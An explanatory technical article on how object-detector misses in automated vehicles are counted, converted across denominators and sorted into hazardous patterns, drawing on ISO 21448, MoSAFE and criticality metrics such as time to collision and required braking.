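# Estimating how often an object detector's misses become hazardous, and how certain the estimate is

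## What is a missed detection, and why does the miss rate not give the collision rate?

An object detector is software that lists the objects in one snapshot from a sensor, giving each a class (such as car, pedestrian or cyclist), a position and a size. Automated cars depend on detectors to find what they must stop for or steer around. Developers of automated trains use them to search the track for obstacles.

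Every detector fails to report some objects. Engineers call each failure a missed detection, or a miss, and machine-learning researchers also call it a false negative. A miss is one kind of misperception, which is any detector output that differs from the truth. Other kinds include reporting a car in the wrong place, at the wrong speed, or on an empty road. Detectors often miss objects, but automated vehicles seldom hit anything, so the great majority of misses must be harmless. A safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough, has to cover the rest, and a detector's ordinary miss rate does not show how many of those there are.

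### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a car has stopped in the lane ahead. A lidar, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses, scans the road ten or twenty times a second, and each scan produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. A frame is one such cloud together with the detector's output for it. The detector, nearly always a neural network, searches the cloud for shapes that resemble road users, gives each candidate a confidence score, and discards those below a set threshold. The detector may miss the stopped car because too few laser pulses came back from the car, because the network scored it too low, or because the engineers set the threshold too high.

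The list goes to the tracker, the component that links detections over time. If the stopped car drops out for a frame or two, the tracker keeps it in memory and passes on a predicted position, so later components are unaffected. This works only if the detector has already found the car, and only for short gaps, because the tracker deletes an object that has been missing from the list for too long.

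The planner takes the tracked objects and chooses a path and a speed. A miss may also have no effect because the object had no bearing on that choice, as when it stood in another lane or the vehicle was already braking for a red light. The planner recalculates many times a second, so if a missed car returns to the list of tracked objects after half a second, the vehicle still brakes, but later. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests on recorded data lack this replanning. Such tests compare the detector's output with the truth, but no planner reacts to that output, so they cannot directly show which errors would have led to a dangerous reaction.

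Finally, the vehicle can brake harder to make up for a late start, as long as enough road is left. At 50 km/h, it travels 1.4 m in a 0.1-second frame and about 42 m in three seconds. A hazardous miss pattern is a sequence of misses that exhausts all of these reserves in a given situation.

### How testers count a miss

Counting misses requires a record of the objects that were really there, called the reference labels or ground truth. The labels are usually boxes that human annotators draw around the objects in recorded sensor data. The tester compares the labels with the detector's list and counts each labelled object that has no match on the list as a miss. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) divides this comparison into fifteen items that a tester should specify, because each can change the count.

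One of these is the matching rule, which in most cases uses either the distance between the centres of the two boxes or how much they overlap. In the tracking contest of nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, the limit is 2 m between centres on the ground plane. Kaul and colleagues observe that under this limit an object placed 2.1 m off counts as missed, though a real planner could cope with an error of that size. Hoss describes a long truck of which the detector has found only the rear end. The centre of the detected box is far from the centre of the real truck, so the test records both a miss and a false detection, even though the detector found the part that matters to the car behind. A looser limit can hide real misses. If the detector misses a cyclist, the rule can pair the cyclist with a stray detection nearby, and the miss is not counted. The nuScenes rules also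 require the classes to match, so a truck reported as a car counts as missed.

Other items determine which objects are included in the comparison. A drone above an intersection can film a cyclist behind a truck whom a street-level lidar cannot detect. According to Hoss, whether that is a miss depends on the purpose of the test. The tracker arguably should have kept track of the cyclist from before the truck blocked the view, but the omission may be irrelevant if the planner always allows for a hidden road user behind a truck. The same problem arises when labels extend beyond the sensor's range. Counting a pedestrian out of range as a miss is reasonable in a test of the vehicle, but not in a test of the software alone. Testers also limit the area they score. nuScenes excludes everything beyond 40 to 50 m, depending on the class, as well as bicycles in bicycle racks.

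The nuScenes dataset labels an object only if it has at least one lidar or radar point on it. If neither sensor receives a return from a pedestrian, that pedestrian gets no label and can't be counted as a miss. This is a particular worry for a safety argument because the miss count then omits the most complete kind of sensor failure.

The number of misses counted also depends on timing. The nuScenes lidar makes twenty sweeps a second, but the contest scores only two frames a second, so nine sweeps in ten are not scored. A late detection is a borderline case, and Hoss advises testers to judge it by when the detector outputs it, because the planner can't use it before then. He also says that when frames follow each other quickly, testers may choose not to count a single missed frame in the middle of a track, because it doesn't affect the driving.

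Hoss concluded that a miss cannot be defined objectively, because labelling always involves some judgement, and that testers should at least publish their choices. Miss rates based on different choices are not comparable, even if they come from the same detector on the same road.

### Recall and what it leaves out

The usual summary of these counts is recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector found:

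recall = matched objects / (matched objects + missed objects)

The miss rate is one minus recall. Counting misses of only the relevant object, frame by frame and under stated conditions, gives the frame miss rate, which is the probability that the detector misses that object in one frame.

Kaul and colleagues ran three combinations of detector and tracker on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, a similar dataset labelled ten times a second. Recall was between 0.30 and 0.57 for trucks and between 0.54 and 0.70 for cars, so 30 to 46 percent of the labelled cars had no match. These misses are partly due to the settings. All three systems used a confidence threshold of 0.1, which means something different for each because their makers calibrated the scores differently, and a lower threshold generally raises recall but produces more phantom detections. Even with a carefully chosen threshold, recall counts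 every miss equally. Missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall exactly as much as missing a car 10 m straight ahead on a collision course.

Recall also doesn't measure how long an object goes undetected. In one Argoverse 2 recording, the system under test missed a car for about 16 seconds while it was driving 0.3 m from the centre line of the vehicle's path. Recall counts this as about 160 separate misses, the same as if the system had missed 160 parked cars for one frame each, which a tracker could have bridged.

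Not every long miss in the lane is a near-collision, though. The two vehicles in that recording approached each other slowly, and then both stopped. Kaul and colleagues calculated that the braking needed to avoid a collision peaked at 2.4 m/s², well short of an emergency stop. The vehicle's recorded motion also did not depend on the detector's output, so the recording cannot show what a vehicle controlled by this detector would have done. Scores based on braking effort are one way to sort such cases.

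A detector can also cause an accident without missing any object, as Hoss notes, if it gets the properties of a detected object wrong. For example, it may misjudge the speed of the car ahead. Hazardous misses therefore account for only some of the collisions that perception errors cause.

### Per frame, per object, per run, per hour, per kilometre

Miss rates also have different denominators, and a rate that looks small with one can look alarming with another. Suppose a detector runs at ten frames a second and has a frame miss rate of 2 percent for a stopped car ahead. Each approach to a stopped car lasts five seconds, or 50 frames. The vehicle averages 50 km/h and approaches a stopped car once every two hours, or once per 100 km.

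| Denominator | Calculation | Missed frames, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | given | 0.02 |
| One stopped car, or one run of the scenario | 50 × 0.02 | 1 |
| One hour of driving | 1 × 0.5 approaches per hour | 0.5 |
| One kilometre | 0.5 / 50 km per hour | 0.01 |

The rates per object and per run are equal here because each run contains one relevant object. They would differ if a run contained a crowd of pedestrians. Converting a rate per run to a rate per hour requires the exposure, which is how often the scenario occurs in service. No detector test provides this figure. Converting the hourly rate to a rate per kilometre requires the average speed.

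All four rows count missed frames, but a missed frame has no consequence by itself. A frame miss rate of 2 percent doesn't determine how often the detector misses a stopped car in all 50 frames of an approach. If misses were independent between frames, the probability would be 0.02<sup>50</sup>, or roughly one approach in 10<sup>85</sup>. If the misses all fell on the same few cars, such as vehicles of an unusual shape, the detector would find 98 percent of stopped cars in every frame and miss the other 2 percent throughout the approach, which is one car every 5,000 km.

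*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a safety target for software that checks whether a car is on a road where its automation may operate. The invented detector could meet such a target by a wide margin or produce 200 times as many events as it allows, and its frame miss rate alone is not enough to tell which.

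Estimating a collision rate from miss counts therefore involves three tasks. First, analysts have to sort misses by consequence, so that they count the miss patterns that are hazardous in particular driving situations. This gives a pattern rate, the probability that such a pattern occurs during one run of the scenario. Second, they have to estimate that rate separately for rain, glare, crowding and other operating conditions that change how often the detector misses, and weight each estimate by exposure to that condition. Third, they have to bound the sampling error, because every test is finite. A test can produce no hazardous patterns even if the true rate is well above zero, so the safety argument needs to include an upper bound on that rate.

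### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, in its ISO 26262 series of standards. A detector can also miss a pedestrian in low sun without any fault, because it has reached the limit of what it can do. A later standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers such insufficiencies. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from the hazards they cause. The circumstance that exposes an insufficiency, here the low sun, is called a triggering condition.

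Under ISO 21448, a developer identifies hazards and triggering conditions, sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, and derives validation targets that can be tested. ISO's example of a criterion is one accident per X km, based on traffic statistics. Its examples of targets are no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours, or one hazardous behaviour of a certain severity in X parking manoeuvres. Because the denominators include kilometres, hours and manoeuvres, complying with the standard requires the conversions above. Validation should also give "a sufficient level of confidence" that the system will meet the criterion. The definitions don't specify X, Y or the level of confidence, so the developer has to choose and justify them.

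The specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It classifies errors by their safety impact and gives guidance on deriving safety requirements for machine-learning components, but it sets no maximum miss rate. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications are too varied, and change too fast, for detailed product requirements, so the specification concentrates on how a developer should build a safety argument for the individual project. In practice, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers attach a measurable performance figure to each AI requirement, estimate the remaining risk from tests across many scenarios, and compare it with the SOTIF target. If the estimate is too high, they tighten the requirements.

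ISO is revising this framework. Work on the next edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, the first part of a planned ISO 8800 series, entered the work programme on 7 October 2026. None of these documents covers trains.

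## Which sequences of misses cause a collision in a given scenario?

One way to find the hazardous misses is to start from the collision and work backwards. An analyst picks a driving situation in which a wrong action by the vehicle would end in a crash, calculates how long the action would have to last, and works out which sequences of misses would make it last that long. The answer depends on the vehicle's brakes, planner and tracker but not on the detector, so engineers can work it out before they test a detector. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gave this derivation a formal basis and applied it to a vehicle with a lidar detector approaching a stopped car.

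### Scenarios and patterns as sets of drives

Salay and colleagues describe a drive as a finite sequence of states, where each state is a snapshot of the vehicle and its surroundings, taken once per frame. Any condition on drives defines the set of drives that meet it, and a hazardous miss pattern consists of two such conditions.

The scenario condition fixes the situation, including how other road users react, so that a particular wrong action ends in a crash. In one of their examples, the vehicle is waiting to turn left, an oncoming car is too close to stop, and the wrong action is to begin the turn. The miss condition describes what the detector gets wrong, and it builds on conditions for single frames, such as "the detector missed a vehicle within 20 m". A miss condition might require this in at least 30 percent of the frames. A drive belongs to the hazardous miss pattern if the whole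 drive meets the scenario condition and some part of it meets the miss condition. (The original term, hazardous misperception pattern, also covers errors such as a wrong position or speed.)

Keeping the two conditions apart allows the collision probability to be split into three factors:

P(collision through this pattern) = P(collision | scenario and pattern) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(scenario)

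The middle factor is the pattern rate and the last is the exposure. Retraining the detector normally changes only the pattern rate. Exposure would also change if the vehicle's driving policy took the detector's weaknesses into account, for example by avoiding busy roads.

### Fourteen misses before a stopped car

The vehicle in the example drives at up to 11.11 m/s (40 km/h). It brakes at 2.01 m/s² comfortably and 2.86 m/s² at most, and it accelerates at up to 3.02 m/s². Its detector produces ten frames a second. The driving policy is to brake comfortably and stop 4 m short of a stopped car. Braking comfortably from full speed takes 30.7 m, so the vehicle starts braking 34.7 m from the car and stops after about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.

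Suppose that the stopped car vanishes from the list of tracked objects partway through. The vehicle stops braking and, in the worst case, accelerates. When the car reappears, the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, and it collides if the remaining distance is too short. With v as the speed when braking stops and t as the length of the interruption, the distances are:

distance left when braking stops = v² / (2 × 2.01) + 4

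distance covered during the interruption = v × t + 3.02 × t² / 2

distance needed to stop afterwards = (v + 3.02 × t)² / (2 × 2.86)

A collision follows if the second and third distances add up to more than the first. The length of interruption needed for this depends on when the interruption begins. At the start of braking, the vehicle is at the speed limit and cannot accelerate, so it can go 1.18 seconds without braking. Just before standstill, it can go about 1.1 seconds. The worst moment is in between, at 6.67 m/s (24 km/h), when an interruption of 0.48 seconds is enough. In that time the vehicle accelerates to 8.1 m/s, and it then needs all of the remaining 11.5 m to stop.

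Salay and colleagues obtained the same 0.48 seconds from physics and simulation. They say the interruption starts 19.65 m from the stopped car, but these equations give 15.06 m for that distance and 19.65 m for the distance covered since braking began.

At ten frames a second, it takes at least five frames without braking to cause a collision. The tracker loses an object only after nine consecutive missed frames, so a collision can happen only if the detector misses the car directly ahead in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames.

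Salay and colleagues define the miss condition as at least 14 such misses anywhere in the drive. The misses need not be consecutive, because some sequences interrupted by detections are also hazardous. For example, two runs of 13 misses with a single detection between them interrupt the braking twice, for four frames each time. If the runs come at the worst moment, the vehicle hits the car.

The nine extra frames are available only if the tracker is already tracking the car. A vehicle that comes round a corner at 24 km/h, with a stopped car 15 m ahead, could hit it after five misses, because the tracker has no earlier detection to use. The scenario condition allows any starting speed above zero, so it includes this case. The figure of 14 is safe only if the condition also requires the detector to have found the car before the approach began.

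### The pattern must be necessary but need not be sufficient

The safety argument depends on the claim that no collision happens without the pattern. If 13 misses could cause one, the calculation would omit the probability of that collision and underestimate the risk. Salay and colleagues write that the probability of a collision in the scenario without the pattern is zero, or approximately zero to allow for small errors in the analysis.

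In this scenario, the pattern does not always lead to a collision. Two separate groups of nine misses make 18 in total, yet the tracker bridges both and the vehicle brakes normally. Exactly 14 misses can be distributed over 55 frames in about 4.4 trillion ways. Only 42 of these are unbroken runs, and only about half of those runs interrupt the braking at a point where half a second is too long to avoid a collision.

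Salay and colleagues deal with this by setting the collision probability given the pattern to 1. Every drive with 14 or more misses then counts as a collision, which can make the estimated risk too high but never too low. If this estimate still meets the safety target, no further work is needed. If it doesn't, the analyst can define a narrower pattern or estimate the collision probability by simulation.

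Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, show how much the estimate depends on requiring a sequence of misses. They reused the stopped-car scenario, including the nine and five frames, for a camera-based detector. Their test data consisted of single images, which can't show sequences of misses, so they treated every missed car ahead as a collision. Their upper bound was 5.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per frame, about 2,300 times the bound that Salay and colleagues calculated for the lidar detector. The camera detector's higher frame miss rate accounts for a factor of only about three, and the rest comes from dropping the requirement of 14 misses. How much that requirement lowers the lidar bound depends heavily on the assumption that misses in different frames are independent.

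Simulation can check both claims. To test necessity, Salay and colleagues propose simulating randomly chosen drives from the scenario and checking that the pattern occurs in every drive that ends in a collision. A single exception caused by misses refutes the claim. To estimate the collision probability, testers inject random miss sequences that fit the pattern and count the runs that end in a collision.

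The second estimate depends on how testers spread the injected misses over time, because the tracker bridges scattered misses but not long runs. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that the persistence of simulated perception errors significantly changed their effect on safety. If testers scatter the misses but the real detector produces them in runs, they will underestimate the collision probability. In that case, leaving the probability at 1 would be safer.

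The necessity test is hard to apply because someone has to establish why each simulated collision happened. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a manual investigation of eight simulated collisions involving Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In one, Apollo never detected a deer at an intersection. In another, it detected a pedestrian at close range and braked too late. Some problems involved the planner as well as perception, and in those cases it is unclear whether the miss pattern was too narrow.

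### An allowance for scenarios nobody analysed

Because a pattern covers only one scenario and a vehicle meets many, Salay and colleagues add up the bounds for all the scenarios they have analysed and add an allowance for the rest. They treat any overlap between two scenarios as a separate scenario to avoid counting a collision twice. A developer can use the total as a risk budget, setting a tighter limit in one scenario to allow a looser one in another.

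The allowance is hard to determine because it concerns situations nobody has thought of. Salay and colleagues give the example of a list of pre-crash scenarios from the US road safety agency NHTSA, which covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. If analysts derive a pattern for every listed scenario in which misperceptions can cause a crash, they could base the allowance on the remaining 0.6 percent. This is a share of crashes, so they would first have to multiply it by a crash rate.

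This assumes that automated vehicles crash in the same situations as human drivers, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption is weak for detectors, which can miss an object that hardly any human driver would overlook. They did not set the allowance for the stopped car because they had analysed only one scenario.

### MoSAFE and its error model

Two members of the group later turned the derivation into a procedure for use with ISO 21448, described in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023). They point out that the standard links insufficiencies to hazardous behaviour but has no concept for errors that are dangerous only in sequence. Their error model, STEAM, defines a hazardous error sequence as a particular series of errors that causes a hazardous behaviour, and a hazardous error pattern as a class of such sequences, defined by their timing and size. The errors may come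 from any component, so a hazardous miss pattern is a special case of a hazardous error pattern. STEAM also has patterns for the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as a braking interruption of a certain total length.

STEAM sorts the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the harm, the sensor input, or both. Road friction affects only the harm, an obstacle's colour affects only what a camera records, and the obstacle's presence in the lane affects both. Analysts can therefore calculate which braking interruptions are dangerous without modelling colours or fog, which they include when they test the detector.

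The procedure is called MoSAFE, short for Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors. Its worked example is an automated speed control that brakes for a stationary vehicle. The controlled vehicle starts at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with comfortable braking of 1 m/s², maximum braking of 8 m/s², and maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². It aims to stop 5 m short of the stationary vehicle, which takes 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 seconds.

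Czarnecki and Kuwajima first model only the vehicle's motion and its driving policy, and interrupt the braking in that model. The shortest interruption that can cause a collision lasts 1.97 seconds, which matches the result from the equations for the stopped car with these values. This is about four times as long as in the earlier example, mainly because the vehicle has much more spare braking capacity.

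Interruptions can vary in number, length and timing, so listing the dangerous combinations would be impractical. Czarnecki and Kuwajima classify them by total duration, relying on a theorem that a single interruption is always worse than several with the same total duration. They omit the proof but give an example in which two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, as did a single one of 2.39 seconds. They also link duration to injury, using the severity classes of ISO 26262, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).

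| Severity class | Impact speed | Shortest total interruption that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | just over 2.29 s |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | just over 2.76 s |
| S3 | above 10.3 m/s | just over 3.57 s |

The next stage uses weakest preconditions, a concept from program verification. The weakest precondition of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. MoSAFE starts with the dangerous output, a long enough interruption in braking, and works backward through the components one at a time.

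The hazardous pattern is easy to identify at the planner's input. The planner in the model keeps its speed or accelerates when there is no tracked vehicle ahead, so it doesn't brake during those steps. Czarnecki and Kuwajima round 1.97 seconds down to 19 steps to be on the safe side, so the pattern is 19 or more steps without the tracked vehicle.

The tracker is harder to analyze, because whether it loses the vehicle depends on how the misses are arranged. Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace the exact set of dangerous inputs with a larger, simpler one. They argue that a tracker can bridge misses but never adds any, so 19 steps without a tracked vehicle require at least 19 misses by the detector. Their pattern for the detector's output is therefore 19 or more misses in 150 frames. It includes many harmless sequences, but it is still necessary for a collision. They add no frames for the tracker's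 memory, because the detector may not have found the vehicle before the approach. If it has, they say, the required number of misses rises by the length of the memory.

The backward reasoning stops at the detector, because nobody can work out which of all possible lidar scans or images would make a large neural network miss a vehicle 19 times. The probability of the pattern therefore has to be estimated from tests.

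Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked their model against WISE-ADS, a complete driving system running in a detailed simulator. After they adjusted the model to the simulated vehicle, an approach took 56 frames, and the model predicted that up to 16 misses would be safe if the detector had found the stationary vehicle before the misses began. They then injected 23 to 27 consecutive misses at the moment the model identified as the worst, running each number 100 times. No runs with 23 misses ended in a collision, but 17 percent of those with 24 did, as did all of those with 27. The model was too cautious mainly because it assumed that the vehicle would accelerate as hard as possible during the misses, and the simulated vehicle accelerated less.

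They then used 24 misses in 56 frames as the pattern for the safety argument. This is a weaker basis than the model's own limit because it leaves out any collisions at 23 misses. None occurred in 100 simulation runs, but the true collision probability at 23 misses could still be almost 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The simulation also relied on the model for the worst moment and for the decision to test only consecutive misses. A pattern of 17 or more misses would have kept the model's safety margin but given a higher estimated risk.

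With the model, the simulation took 500 runs and 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that searching through random miss sequences would have taken orders of magnitude more simulation. They applied the approach to six scenarios, including a slower vehicle merging in front and a failure to yield at a stop-controlled intersection. Some scenarios required other error patterns, such as consecutive errors only, or consecutive errors at the start of the scenario. They left steering errors for future work.

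### Deriving patterns by computer

For small systems, software can find the exact hazardous pattern. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway by camera. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite number of states, including one for an error such as leaving the taxiway. Their algorithm works backwards from the error state and removes every sequence of position estimates that could lead there. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption about the neural network, meaning that the aircraft is safe if and only if the network's outputs stay among them. The removed sequences correspond to a hazardous pattern, without the many harmless cases that the 14-miss rule includes. The method needs models of the controller and the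 motion that are simple enough to search completely.

An assumption of this kind shows whether a system is safe, but not how unsafe it is if the network sometimes violates the assumption. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measure how often the network gives each possible output in each true state. They measure this separately for different environments, because a taxiing network estimated the heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. They combine these frequencies with the controller and the motion to form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. They can then calculate the probability of reaching the error state directly by matrix multiplication, without defining a pattern or setting a collision probability to 1.

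The chain assumes that, given the true state and the environment, the detector's output at each step is independent of its earlier outputs. A detector that keeps missing one oddly shaped car would therefore look safer than it is, unless the state included the car's shape.

### What a new tracker or planner changes

Retraining the detector doesn't change the pattern, but a new tracker or planner can. The table shows the stopped-car example recalculated with one change at a time.

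| Change to the example | Critical time without braking | Fewest misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 s | 14 |
| Vehicle coasts during the interruption | 1.09 s | 20 |
| Maximum braking of 8 m/s² | 0.93 s | 19 |
| Vehicle aims to stop 2 m short, not 4 m | 0.34 s | 13 |
| Full braking starts 0.2 s after the car reappears | 0.48 s, including the delay | 12 |
| Tracker needs three detections to report the car again | 0.48 s | 12 |
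| Tracker loses the car after four missed frames | 0.48 s | 9 |
| Detector never found the car before the approach | 0.48 s | 5 |

If the number rises, the old pattern remains valid but overstates the risk. If it falls, the old pattern no longer covers every collision, and the safety argument fails even though the detector is no worse. Some changes that lower the number look like improvements, such as shortening the tracker's memory, which removes phantom objects sooner.

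The row with three detections also shows that a tracker can add misses, contrary to the premise that it never does. Many trackers wait for several detections before they report a new object, to avoid reacting to false detections, and after a long gap the stopped car counts as new. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, found a related effect in simulated highway driving. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the returning vehicle as newly detected, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. Counting only the missed frames would underestimate such an interruption, so the tracker model has to include the time it takes to recover.

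A planner that can steer around obstacles can avoid a collision after a longer run of misses than one that can only brake. Kaul and colleagues describe a vehicle ahead that the system missed for 38 frames. By then, braking alone would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change would have been enough. An analyst can count on the lane change only if the next lane is free, so the scenario has to specify whether it is.

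### Driving systems without a separate detector

The derivation requires one software component to pass a list of objects to another. Some newer driving systems don't do this, because they use a single neural network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into a planned path. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider how far MoSAFE applies to these systems. The vehicle-level analysis still works, since 1.97 seconds without braking is equally dangerous whatever software caused it. The backward reasoning also works for jointly trained systems that combine neural networks with conventional algorithms, as long as engineers can interpret what passes between the components.

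This approach doesn't work for systems that consist mainly of neural networks, even if they are divided into modules. The modules exchange arrays of numbers with no defined meaning, so an analyst cannot state which sequences of them are hazardous. A decoder can extract a list of objects from the numbers, but according to Czarnecki and Kuwajima the list is incomplete. An object might be missing from the list and still influence the planned path, or appear on it and have no influence, so misses on the decoded list are neither necessary nor sufficient for a braking interruption. Testers can still count the interruptions directly by running the whole system in a simulator that generates realistic sensor data and reacts to the vehicle's movements. This gives a rate of hazardous behaviour, which recordings of past drives cannot supply.

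## How are recorded misses sorted into hazardous and harmless ones?

The stopped-car analysis starts with a collision and works back to the misses that could cause it. Testers can also start with the misses, by running a detector on recorded drives, listing the objects it missed, and estimating what each miss would have required of a vehicle that relied on the detector. This method needs no list of scenarios, so it can find dangerous misses in situations nobody has analysed. The difficulty is that recorded drives nearly always end safely, because the driver saw the objects that the detector missed.

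Sorting methods differ in how much of the vehicle's reaction they include. The simplest methods use only the object's distance and speed. More realistic ones calculate the braking needed or check whether a planner would have acted differently, and the most realistic insert the miss into a simulated drive.

### Distance and time to collision

Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is closing on it. A vehicle travelling at 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) towards a stopped car 20 m ahead has a time to collision of 1.8 seconds. Testers call a missed object critical if this time is below a threshold, and published thresholds range from 1 to 4 seconds. The measure fails when one car follows another closely at the same speed. The closing speed is then zero and the time to collision is infinite, yet missing the car ahead would be dangerous as soon as it braked.

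A minimum distance avoids this problem. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) uses the one from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe driving. For a stationary object ahead, the RSS distance is the distance the vehicle covers while accelerating for a short response time plus the distance it then needs to stop, as in the stopped-car example. Volk and colleagues predict where everyone will be over a period 10 percent longer than the vehicle needs to brake to a standstill. They count a miss as critical if the missed object comes within the RSS distance during that period. They ignore traffic lights, because a driver who should stop at a red light might not.

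Other measures give each object a weight. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposed safety-weighted recall, in which missing a dangerous object lowers the score more than missing an irrelevant one. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains that the weight combines scores for the object's distance, whether its path leads to a collision, and how soon the collision would happen.

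A weighted average can still hide one fatal miss among many correct detections. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the worst miss sixteen times the normal weight and the next worst four times. In one simulation of a vehicle approaching an intersection, the sensor model missed the car that was about to hit it. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, while the paper's safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. Such scores help compare detectors, but they can't be converted into a number of hazardous misses per hour.

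*Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) tested the common measures on 159 collisions from DeepAccident, a simulated dataset based on US crash reports. The test used the true positions of both vehicles, without a detector, and counted the frames in which each measure marked the other car as critical. Time to collision marked it as critical in 17 percent of frames with a threshold of 1 second and 35 percent with 4 seconds. Some of the unmarked frames are harmless, since a car six seconds from impact is not yet urgent. But in at least one collision the first warning came only 0.2 seconds before impact, and in 2 percent of collisions no warning came at all.

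Two measures, a set of minimum distances for motorways called SACRED and a formula called time to accident, marked the other car in 98 percent of frames. Every frame contained a car that was about to crash, so the test could not show whether these measures also mark harmless objects. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, checked this on 5.5 million labelled objects from the same dataset.

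| Measure | Frames in which it marked the colliding car | Share of marked objects that were critical | Share of critical objects that it marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 17–35% | 99% | 8% |
| RSS distance | 17–19% | 70% | 24% |
| SACRED | 98% | 8% | 80% |
| Time to accident | 98% | 8% | 97% |

The two measures that looked best in the first test mark nearly everything as hazardous. Time to accident does this because its published formula includes speeds but no distance, so it can't distinguish a car 5 m away from one 50 m away.

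The last two columns depend on which objects count as critical, and no dataset records that. Gamerdinger and colleagues labelled objects with a rule that combines existing measures with a calculation of whether the object could reach the vehicle's path. The 8 percent for time to collision therefore measures agreement with a cautious rule, and doesn't show that time to collision overlooks 92 percent of real dangers. They also trained a statistical model that reproduced 94 percent of the critical labels, but they tuned its threshold on the test data, and this figure also measures agreement with the rule.

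### Two filters for possible collisions

Kaul and colleagues first check whether a collision with the missed object was possible, and then calculate how hard the vehicle would have had to brake.

Their main filter uses reachable sets. A reachable set is the area that a road user could occupy at a given moment if it brakes, accelerates and steers within set limits. Kaul and colleagues represent it as an ellipse, centred on the point the road user would reach at constant velocity. After τ seconds, its size in metres is:

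half-length = 2.25 + 1.25 × τ²

half-width = 0.9 + τ²

The first terms are based on a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. The second terms allow for braking at up to 3 m/s² and for accelerating forwards or sideways at up to 2 m/s². The filter checks whether the two ellipses overlap at each tenth of a second up to five seconds ahead, and it keeps the miss if it finds any overlap.

Because the time is squared, the ellipses grow quickly. After three seconds, each extends 9.9 m to either side, so two cars that are level with each other and 19 m apart count as a possible collision. After five seconds, the limit on that distance is almost 52 m. The filter has no information about lanes, kerbs or crash barriers, so it counts oncoming cars as possible collisions even when they are on the far side of a divided road. However, it could still exclude a car ahead that brakes harder than 3 m/s².

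The alternative filter predicts a single path for each vehicle and keeps a miss only if the vehicles' outlines overlap. The outlines are rectangles, and two rectangles are apart if a straight line fits between them. The separating axis theorem reduces this to a check in four directions. This filter discards far more misses, including some that matter. For example, it discards a missed car that is waiting at the roadside and pulls out two seconds later, because the car's predicted path shows no collision.

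### Required braking

For a miss that passes the filter, Kaul and colleagues calculate the constant braking that would just avoid a collision, assuming that the vehicle notices the object in that frame and reacts 0.3 seconds later. They solve the equations numerically, but the solution can be written as:

required braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × distance left) − object's acceleration

Both the closing speed and the distance left are the values at the end of the reaction time. The object's acceleration is negative if it is braking, which raises the requirement. For a stationary object at distance R and a vehicle at speed v, this becomes:

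required braking = v² / (2 × (R − 0.3 × v))

At 11.11 m/s, the vehicle covers 3.3 m before it reacts. If the object is 20 m ahead, 16.7 m remain, and the vehicle has to brake at 3.7 m/s². If the object is 15 m ahead, 11.7 m remain, and it has to brake at 5.3 m/s².

Kaul and colleagues call a miss safe below 2 m/s², moderate up to 4, critical up to 6 and imminent above 6. At this speed the critical threshold corresponds to 18.8 m, so the two distances fall on either side of it. Below 9.5 m, the result reaches the cap of 10 m/s², which is roughly the limit of tyres on a dry road.

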